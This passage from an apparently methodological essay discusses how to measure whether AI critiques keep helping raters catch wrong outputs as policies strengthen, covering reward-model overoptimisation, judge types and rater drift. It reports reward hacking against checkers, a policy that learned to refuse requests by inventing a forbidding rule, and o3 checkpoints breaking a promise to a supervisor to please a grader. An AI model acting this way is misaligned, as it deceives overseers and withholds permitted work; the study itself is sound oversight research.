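Matching on difficulty is more flexible. Researchers can measure difficulty by how often a range of other models solve each question, then compare wrong outputs from questions with similar success rates. Some bias remains if the strong policy's errors fall at the harder end of each group. A more basic problem is that a question can be hard to solve without its wrong answers being hard to recognise. When Zhou and colleagues divided problems into four groups by difficulty, AI raters rejected correct solutions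 more often on the harder ones, but their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no clear trend. Matching on success rates might therefore correct false rejection more than false acceptance. For false acceptance, it would be better to match questions on how often raters accept a third policy's wrong answers to them, though collecting those judgments costs more.

The remaining option is to model each question's difficulty statistically. For wrong outputs, a researcher could fit

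log odds of acceptance = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*h* + *β*₃*sh* + *u*

where *s* is policy strength, *h* is 1 if the rater has a critique and 0 otherwise, and *u* is a separate term for each question. This uses every wrong output, including those from questions that only one policy failed. The usual version assumes that *u* is unrelated to policy strength, but the strong policy's errors come from harder questions. When there are few judgments per question, the model adjusts too little for difficulty and attributes some of its effect to strength. Adding each question's success rate to the model reduces this bias. Estimating every *u* freely avoids the assumption, but questions that only one policy failed then say nothing about the difference between policies, as in Wen and colleagues' method.

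The coefficient *β*₃ is on the log-odds scale. If it is zero, the odds ratio stays constant as policies get stronger, but the assistance effect in percentage points may still change. Researchers who want the effect in percentage points should use the fitted model to predict acceptance on a common set of questions.

Selection doesn't affect the comparison between arms at a single strength level if different raters judge the same outputs with and without critiques, because the questions are then identical in both arms. It becomes a problem only when researchers compare strength levels.

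### Choosing the main comparison in advance

At each strength level, researchers should report the false acceptance and false rejection rates in both arms, and the number of outputs used to calculate each rate. Readers can then calculate every quantity discussed here from these figures and the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. The reporting guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describe a similar layout for studies of two exposures, showing their separate and joint effects so that readers can examine them on more than one scale.

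A single summary score cannot replace separate acceptance rates for wrong and correct outputs. The macro-F1 score that Elasky and colleagues used works well for comparing formats on the same answers, but it changes with the share of outputs that are correct. If raters accept 40% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, macro-F1 is 0.74 when half the outputs are correct and 0.70 when 90% are. A researcher who compared policies by this score would wrongly report that the raters' judgment had declined.

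Verbal descriptions can also obscure the result. Quinn and colleagues write that their judge passed failed attempts "roughly half as often" as the other judge, but its rate was 11.5% compared with 17.3%, which is only a third lower.

Researchers who choose among the many defensible measures after seeing the data can usually find one that favours their view. The best main comparison is probably the change in assisted false acceptance, in percentage points, between the weakest and strongest policies on questions of similar difficulty. Its direction does not depend on the scale, and percentage points convert easily into numbers of errors. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) describes a similar consensus in epidemiology that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions.

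Researchers should also decide two things beforehand. The first is how large a rise would matter, since this determines how many judgments they need. The second is how much extra false rejection they would tolerate in the assisted arm, since without a limit, a critic that persuaded raters to reject everything would count as a complete success. The changes in the assistance effect and in *d′* can be secondary comparisons, and researchers should report the unadjusted rates beside those adjusted for difficulty.

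Zhang's study of leaky programming tests shows one way to enforce such a plan. AI models wrote and ran much of the analysis, but they could not calculate any total for wrongly rewarded programs until Zhang had signed the specification. The main figures were also recalculated independently from the raw logs before they were reported.

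## Varying optimisation and policy size against a fixed evaluator

Measuring how false acceptance changes with policy strength requires several policies of different strengths and a fixed evaluator. With human raters, each additional level of strength requires another round of paid judgments, and Wen and colleagues compared only two levels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model instead of human raters. Several later studies copy their design.

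### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues started with a reward model of 6 billion parameters that an earlier OpenAI project had trained on human preferences. They treated its scores as the raters' true opinions and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as better. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These smaller models supplied the training reward for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

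A small model imitates the gold model imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model imperfectly imitates people's judgments. But the researchers could use the gold model to score any output at any stage with almost no effort, so they could see when the training reward and the gold score began to diverge.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest training reward out of 10 was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado. The training reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

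In this design, the gold model stands in for human ratings rather than for correctness. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not capture a second source of overoptimisation, in which raters choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. False acceptance belongs to this second source, so an experiment on it can borrow their method but also needs labels showing which outputs are correct.

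### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by KL distance. For each output *y* of the optimised policy *π*, take the logarithm of how much more likely *π* is to produce it than the starting policy *π*₀ was, then average over the outputs of *π*:

KL = E[log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))]

At 4 nats, a typical output is about *e*⁴, or 55, times as likely as it was at the start.

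For best-of-*n* sampling, the distance follows from *n* alone. Rank everything the starting policy might write by training reward, and let *u* be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-*n* makes that output *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. Ties are common under a pass-or-fail reward such as Wen and colleagues' two-test rule. If half of a policy's programs pass, best-of-*n* can't move it more than log 2, or about 0.7 nats, from the original policy, however many samples are drawn. Best-of-*n* therefore needs a graded reward to produce a wide range of policy strengths.

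The researchers found that the curves were simplest when they used the square root of the KL distance, *d* = √KL. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these two forms fitted the gold score *R*:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The coefficient *α* reflects how fast the score rises at first, and *β* reflects how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Researchers estimate both from the data separately for each method.

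To find the best-of-*n* peak, set the slope *α* − 2*βd* to zero, which gives *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The score there is *α*²/(4*β*). (A caption in the paper gives *α*/(2*β*) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or *n* near 147:

| *n* | KL distance (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
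| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1). A small error in the coefficients can therefore move the peak a long way. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 20, or about 400 nats, but with *β* = 0.20 it is at about 3,000 nats. The same change in *β* moves the best-of-*n* peak only from 4 nats to 6.25. Data collected before a reinforcement-learning curve turns down are therefore weak evidence of where it will peak.

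Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* form when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it by running the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new scores well. In the invented example, the score has hardly begun to fall by *n* = 1,000, so a forecast of this kind can be difficult. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning form successfully, but they had already seen the later data when they chose it. The reinforcement-learning form cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but a version without this defect extrapolated much worse.

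Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to optimisation producing outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, which it scores unreliably. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, which fits this explanation. If the training reward were just the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and noise both followed bell curves, the gold score would rise more slowly than the training reward but never fall. Selecting for a high training reward would select partly for noise, in proportion to the variances. For example, if the noise had a third of the variance of the gold score, three quarters of any increase in training reward would be real.

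Other data favour one curve less clearly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies to write summaries using methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning form fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in *d*, the square root of KL distance, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning form. So *d* seems a good choice of axis, but the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

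### Steps, KL distance or training reward

KL distance measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. A policy that switched from British to American spelling would increase its distance without getting better or worse. A small change aimed precisely at the reward could change a policy's behaviour a lot while adding little distance.

The two methods of optimisation also increase KL distance from the starting policy at very different rates. Best-of-*n* picks one of *n* samples from the starting policy, and its distance grows with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, building on the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on KL distance, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the starting policy than best-of-*n* did, both to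 reach its peak and to decline from it. A policy trained to 10 nats has therefore usually undergone much less optimisation than one that picks the best of 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare methods.

The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against training reward, the quantity both methods raise directly. However, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between training reward and gold score, and later reached a higher gold score.

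But the training reward can stop rising while the policy continues to change. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against seven kinds of faulty checker while an exact checker scored every output. Rewards based only on the final outcome reached their maximum within a few steps, so all the later checkpoints would overlap on a plot against training reward. Different reward models also use different scales, so training reward works as an axis only for runs that share a reward model.

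Training steps are the easiest measure of optimisation to record, but they are also the hardest to compare between runs. For example, Kenton and colleagues used a lower learning rate in their runs with a critic, so a given number of steps meant less optimisation.

| Horizontal axis | Suitable for comparing | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Checkpoints of one run | Runs differ in learning rate, batch size or method |
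| KL distance | Policies optimised by one method from one starting model | Methods differ |
| Training reward | Methods that optimise the same reward | The reward has reached its maximum |

In experiments on critiques, the choice of axis affects the shape of the curve, and so any forecast beyond the last checkpoint. It does not affect the difference between assisted and unassisted raters at a given checkpoint, if both judge the same outputs. It also does not affect a rise in assisted false acceptance from one checkpoint to the next, as long as the axis puts the checkpoints in the same order.

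Researchers could also vary policy strength by changing the penalty on KL distance that developers often add to training. Gao and colleagues found that raising the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Saving checkpoints from one run without the penalty would take less compute.

### Larger policies against the same evaluator

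Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL distance, and the gap between training reward and gold score was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The result was similar with a much larger reward model. They tried only two policy sizes, and describe this part of the work as brief.

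*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for three newer policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini checked their answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and a panel of reference judges checked its decisions. The larger policies did better by the panel's standards. The panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes.

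This share differs from the false acceptance rate because its denominator is all the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly accepted, rather than all the criteria that were unmet. A larger policy usually leaves fewer criteria unmet, so the same number of wrongly credited criteria would be a larger fraction of the unmet ones. The false acceptance rate could therefore have risen with policy size even though the reported share did not.

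In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. The methods they tested use the policy itself in place of a reward model, so making the policy larger also improves the model of people's preferences. Because the evaluator changed with the policy, these results do not show that larger policies are safer against a fixed evaluator.

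In the broadest recent comparison, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. At each update, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge model chose the better one, and training made that kind of story more likely. Some judges reasoned in writing before they chose, and others gave only the answer. For the gold ratings, the researchers converted the choices of a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes, into Elo ratings. They recorded these every 10 steps for about 460 steps.

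Against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also began to decline first:

| Policy size (parameters) | When its gold rating peaked under the reasoning judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end of the run |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end of the run |
| 4 billion | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 |

Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating by the judge it trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On the Elo scale, a fall of that size means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

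Against an answer-only judge of the same size, larger policies did better throughout the range. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating at step 450, near the end of the run. Whether larger policies overoptimised sooner therefore depended on the kind of judge, which an experiment with only one kind could not have shown.

Both patterns are uncertain because each curve comes from a single training run and ratings jump between neighbouring checkpoints. Between steps 450 and 460, the 4-billion policy's gold rating fell by 76 points, while that of a comparison run with an untrained judge rose by 128. The highest of 47 noisy ratings can easily be some way from the true peak. The difference between steps 130 and 320 is probably too large for this noise to explain, but a second run with a different random seed could still give a different order.

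Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the location of the peak. Raychev and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because they locate the peak by training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL distance. A larger policy that moved faster could peak after fewer steps but at the same distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy moved more slowly per step, but that need not hold for another training method. The later study can't show whether the two findings conflict, because its surviving KL records had been smoothed and processed in other ways that the researchers could not fully reconstruct. Some of the values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance.

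The evaluators also differed in size relative to the policies. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison of policy sizes, the reward model had only 12 million parameters, and both policies were at least a hundred times larger. Raychev and colleagues' policies ranged from about a seventh of the judge's size to twice its size. The tasks, model families and training methods differed as well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train policies of several sizes from one family against one evaluator, record both training steps and KL distance, and repeat each run.

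A larger policy starts training with different outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares training from three starting conditions, all of which already included some outputs that exploited the checker. In the first, correctness fell throughout while acceptance rose. In the second, correctness began to fall only later. In the third, both rose throughout the recorded period. So when two model sizes produce different curves, researchers should first check how many checker-exploiting outputs each model produced before training.

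### Judges that reason before they answer

On a fixed set of stories, Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than their answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained against answer-only judges received higher ratings from the gold judge. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs was therefore a poor predictor of how highly the gold judge would rate policies trained against it.

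In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that reasoned and judges that did not. With non-reasoning judges, the gold score rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold score seems to have kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster.

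How the judges were trained probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues first taught their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this stage and used reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, policies trained against the reasoning judges also overoptimised. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was itself an answer-only model. In both studies, then, the judges that did best had learned to judge the way the gold judge did.

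The rising gold scores may be weak evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind them and found that one policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge rated these outputs highly, so its scores could not reveal the failure. In an experiment on false acceptance, a curve without a downturn is therefore reassuring only if the source of the gold labels does not share the evaluator's blind spots.

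The sudden acceleration also shows that forecasts from early training can be wrong, since a smooth curve fitted to that data would not have predicted it. Gao and colleagues thought their own curves might stop being accurate once policies were capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, which they believed the models of 2022 could not do.

### How many ratings the training reward needs

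If the reward model learns from too few ratings, a policy optimised against it will find outputs that score well but would not convince a person. The policy's false acceptance rate among human raters might then stay low for a reason unrelated to the raters' skill. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of ratings in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

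Their mathematical model treats optimisation as choosing from a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The learner sees *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and may move the policy by at most *K* nats. A share *p* of the responses is relevant to any one prompt. The largest possible gain in average true reward is then

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

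The first term in the braces limits how selective the policy can be. The second arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The learner has no data on any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The logarithm appears because the average maximum of *m* draws from a normal distribution grows in proportion to √log *m*.

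Moving the policy further than about log(*pM*) nats brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. The useful KL distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons extend it by only about 2.3 nats. If the limit were 4 nats, this would raise it to 6.3 and increase the largest possible gain by about a quarter. The formula gives only an upper limit and doesn't describe how steeply the true reward falls when a policy moves too far.

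Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached for each *M*, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the predicted √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The fit was also good when the researchers made the labels noisy or replaced best-of-*n* with a calculation that approximates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or collect human ratings.

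The size of *p* is unknown for real tasks, so researchers can't use the formula to calculate how many ratings a particular experiment needs, but it is more useful for planning changes. A researcher who wants to push the strongest policy a few nats further should expect to multiply the number of ratings, not add a few hundred. There also seems to be a minimum number of ratings, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

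Developers can also collect fresh ratings and replace the reward model during training. If the total distance *d* is divided into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by *βd* log *k*. They assume that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that distances add up. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters want, but they carry over the raters' own mistakes. Replacing the reward model may therefore improve human approval and also make the policy better at exploiting the errors that people miss.

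### Four checkpoints of one run

Comparing checkpoints from a single run keeps the model's size, starting point and training method the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, which used four such checkpoints.

As a control, the researchers left out the grader and set users, developers or an invented European law against each other. Later checkpoints changed comparatively little in this setting, so a stronger response to training documents in general does not by itself explain why they sided with the grader. The trend towards siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer ones in which the model worked as an agent.

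In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its work. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

For their main results on coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured such gaps in log-odds, also called logits:

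logit(*F*) = log(*F*/(1 − *F*))

They chose the logit scale because percentage-point changes are limited near 0% and 100%. A behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time can rise by only 5 points, however strongly the model responds. On the logit scale, the gap in the promise test grows from 0.7 to 4.2. They added one imaginary case of each kind before calculating the rate, so that no logit would be infinite.

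The concern for an experiment on critiques is that a policy adapting to its grader could make different errors when raters have a critic.

### Fitting false acceptance with and without critiques

Adapting Gao and colleagues' method to critiques requires two changes. Raters, with and without a critic's help, take the place of the gold reward model, and separate gold labels identify the wrong outputs. Each checkpoint then gives an unassisted false acceptance rate *U* and an assisted rate *A*. These rates don't start at zero and can't exceed 100%, so Gao and colleagues' curves do not suit them. A simple alternative is to fit a straight line to each on the logit scale:

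logit(*U*) = *a*<sub>U</sub> + *b*<sub>U</sub>*d*

logit(*A*) = *a*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub>*d*

This is the regression from the previous section with *d* as the measure of policy strength, and the difference *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>U</sub> is the coefficient *β*₃.

There is some theoretical reason to expect roughly straight lines. Suppose the wrong answers to a question vary in how convincing they are, raters accept any that pass a threshold, and convincingness and training reward both follow bell curves, with correlation *ρ*. Optimising the reward as efficiently as possible to a distance *d* raises its average by √2 *d* standard deviations, and average convincingness by *ρ*√2 *d*. The *z* value of the false acceptance rate, as used for *d′* earlier, then increases linearly with *d*. Logits behave much like *z* values except at the extremes.

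The rates below are invented. Unassisted raters start by accepting 30% of wrong outputs, with a slope of 0.4 per unit of *d*. Assisted raters start at 15%, and the last two columns show two possible slopes for them.

| *d* | Best-of-*n* equivalent | Unassisted, slope 0.4 | Assisted, slope 0.2 | Assisted, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| 2 | 147 | 49% | 21% | 28% |
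| 3 | 22,000 | 59% | 24% | 37% |

If the slopes are equal, the gap between unassisted and assisted raters widens from 15 to 22 percentage points, but the share of wrong outputs that assisted raters accept still more than doubles. With an assisted slope of 0.2, critiques slow the rise by more than half without stopping it. They stop it only if *b*<sub>A</sub> is zero or negative. Researchers should therefore look at *b*<sub>A</sub> first, then use *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>U</sub> to check whether the critic's advantage over unassisted rating is shrinking.

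The comparison depends heavily on which verdicts the policy trained on. In the model above, the slope is proportional to *ρ*, the correlation between what the training reward favours and what convinces the rater. A reward that imitates unassisted raters should correlate more closely with what convinces them than with what convinces raters who have read a critique. The assisted slope would then be lower, even if the critic had a weakness that a policy could easily learn to exploit. To test the critic fairly, researchers need a second policy from the same starting model, trained on a reward that imitates assisted raters. If *b*<sub>A</sub> is small for the first policy and large for the second, the critic works only on policies that were not optimised against it.

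Raters also have to judge new outputs from every checkpoint. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for automatic checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, and that these rates may understate how often a policy in training produces wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Nobody has measured this difference directly.

A straight line may not fit, and two checkpoints are too few to tell. False acceptance should level off if the policy only selects among existing errors, as calculated earlier, but it could jump if the policy discovers a new trick. With five or six checkpoints, researchers can test whether adding a *d*² term improves the fit. They should space the checkpoints evenly in *d*, because even spacing in training steps may crowd them into part of the range. Best-of-*n* alone covers only the lower part of the range, since reaching *d* = 3 takes about 22,000 samples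 per question.

The fit also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong sums their checker accepted by keeping only errors on one side of the right answer. Training still drove the checker's false acceptance rate close to 100%, and the policies ended up worse than with the full range. If something similar happened with raters, the logit at late checkpoints would depend on a few rejections, and the slope would reflect little more than chance.

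Gao and colleagues' forecast suggests a stricter test than checking how well the lines fit. Researchers can fit both lines to the weaker checkpoints and publish a prediction for the strongest one before raters judge it. If assisted raters accept far more wrong outputs than predicted, the strongest checkpoint probably makes errors that the weaker ones seldom make, and researchers should not use the fitted slope to predict how raters will do against stronger policies.

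## Keeping the raters and their assistance constant

A slope fitted across checkpoints measures the effect of policy strength only if the raters who judge the last checkpoint are as good as those who judged the first. This is hard to ensure with human raters, who learn which errors to look for and tire during long sessions. They may also share tips, so if one rater discovers a trick the policy often uses, everyone's false acceptance rate can fall. Raters who have a critic may come to trust it too much or start ignoring it.

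### Fact-checkers who got better

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes how much raters changed during a fact-checking project at Google DeepMind. The raters came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had no special training in fact-checking. They judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict was the gold label.

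Some raters had an AI assistant, which split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

In the first wave, 475 raters worked alone and were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was more accurate. A developer would want people to judge these sentences, so the researchers used them to compare forms of assistance.

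The second wave had ten conditions, each with its own group of raters, averaging about 72 per group. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives the share of correct judgments on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
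| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but 67.3% fits the rest of the data.)

Evidence alone helped raters when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they did alone, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Two other forms of assistance, search results without selected evidence and a pair of opposing arguments, made no detectable difference in either case, perhaps because raters ignored them.

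The researchers later reopened the task to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit. Raters who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than raters working alone.

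In the second wave, raters with this fullest assistance were slightly more accurate than unassisted raters, though the difference could have been due to chance. The assistance seems to have become harmful because unassisted raters improved between the waves, while the accuracy of raters who saw the AI's conclusions changed little.

Practice may not explain all of the improvement. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Raters in the last wave could also join several conditions, so some unassisted raters may have learned from evidence they saw in another condition. Both waves used the same sentences, so a change in the sentences does not explain the improvement.

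If a research team had tested a weak policy in the second wave and a strong one in the last, it would have seen the benefit of evidence fall from 6 points to almost nothing and the fullest assistance turn from harmless to harmful. The team would probably have concluded that assistance stops working as policies get stronger, although the change in raters caused both results. This mistake is easy to make because developers usually finish their weak policies first. Raters' improvement can also hide a real effect. If practice lowers false acceptance by 10 points while a stronger policy raises it by 10, the unassisted curve looks flat.

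### Trust that moves during a session

Practice affects raters with or without a critic, and raters who have one can also come to trust it more or less within a single session. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to work through 30 simulated cases. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice, made a final decision and then learned the right answer. After each case they rated their trust in the system. When they had disagreed with the system and it was wrong, they switched to its misdiagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust was not assigned at random, so some of this difference may reflect which doctors were trusting.

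Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people adjusted their trust to an assistant's accuracy only when they learned the right answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. With feedback after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Raters who use a critic for weeks, rather than for five conversations, may notice more. Still, experimenters should not assume that assisted raters will notice when a critic starts to miss a stronger policy's errors.

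Doing more research does not necessarily correct misplaced trust either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After searching online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Experimenters should therefore tell every rater the same thing about the policy and the critic. They can give feedback during a practice phase, but should withhold it once the judgments count. Withholding feedback keeps raters' trust steadier and resembles ordinary rating work, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

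### Judging every strength level at once

The simplest remedy is to finish training all the policies before anyone judges them, then collect all the judgments in the same period. Experimenters randomly assign which raters work with a critic and which outputs each rater sees. Each session includes outputs from every strength level, in random order. Raters will still learn, tire and talk to one another, but this will affect all the strength levels about equally.

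Raters should not know which policy wrote an output, and in Wen and colleagues' study they did not. Hiding the policy's name may not be enough, because a rater who sees only a strong policy's work may notice that most of it is correct and begin to accept outputs by default. Giving each rater a mix of outputs from different policies reduces this problem, and so does showing the same share of wrong outputs from each policy. Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions. On 200 of them, both versions of the policy were right or both were wrong, with a balance of the two, and on the other 50 only one version was right. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate the rates for typical outputs.

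Raters may also get assistance from their own AI tools, which the experimenter does not control. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface so that raters could not paste code into ChatGPT, but raters could still upload a screenshot. If raters in an unassisted arm secretly use chatbots, their evaluations will improve whenever a company releases a better chatbot. Supervised sessions on computers without internet access are safer, at least for tasks that don't require research.

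Raters need the same time limit at every policy strength. Setting limits for the assisted and unassisted arms is harder, because every form of assistance Jain and colleagues tested made raters take longer. With equal limits, the experiment measures whether reading critiques helps raters more than spending that time checking on their own. If the assisted arm gets extra reading time, the experiment measures what critiques add to a fixed amount of checking. Developers pay raters by the hour, so equal limits more closely match their decision about whether to provide critiques.

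Pay should be constant too. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but unassisted raters did better on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1% correct, compared with 61.4% without a bonus). Among raters offered the bonus, the benefit of evidence was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

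Sometimes researchers can't judge everything at once, for example when they want to add a new model a year later. They can then have raters judge a common set of outputs again in every wave. In this invented example, the figures are false acceptance rates:

| Arm | Wave 1, weak policy | Wave 2, strong policy | Wave 2, weak policy's outputs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 30% | 30% | 20% |
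| Assisted | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The first two columns suggest that critiques helped with the weak policy and did nothing for the strong one. The last column shows that unassisted raters had improved on identical outputs while assisted raters had not. The improvement multiplied the unassisted raters' odds of accepting a wrong output by

(20/80) / (30/70) = 0.58

Dividing the first-wave raters' odds of accepting the strong policy's wrong outputs by the critic's odds ratio gives (30/70)/0.58 = 0.73. These raters would therefore have accepted about 42% of those outputs without critiques and 30% with them. False acceptance rose in both arms, but the critic was still useful, with an odds ratio of 0.58 for both policies.

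This correction assumes that practice helped raters catch the strong policy's errors as much as the weak policy's. If raters had learned to catch only errors typical of the weak policy, the correction would be too large. The common set should therefore include outputs from several policies, and returning raters should get items from it that they have not seen.

### One arm or both for each rater

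In Jain and colleagues' second wave, each rater worked in a single condition, so nobody could carry habits from one form of assistance to another. But one group may happen to contain better raters, and averaging out that difference takes more raters. If each rater works both with and without the critic, differences in skill mostly cancel, but the first half of the work can affect the second.

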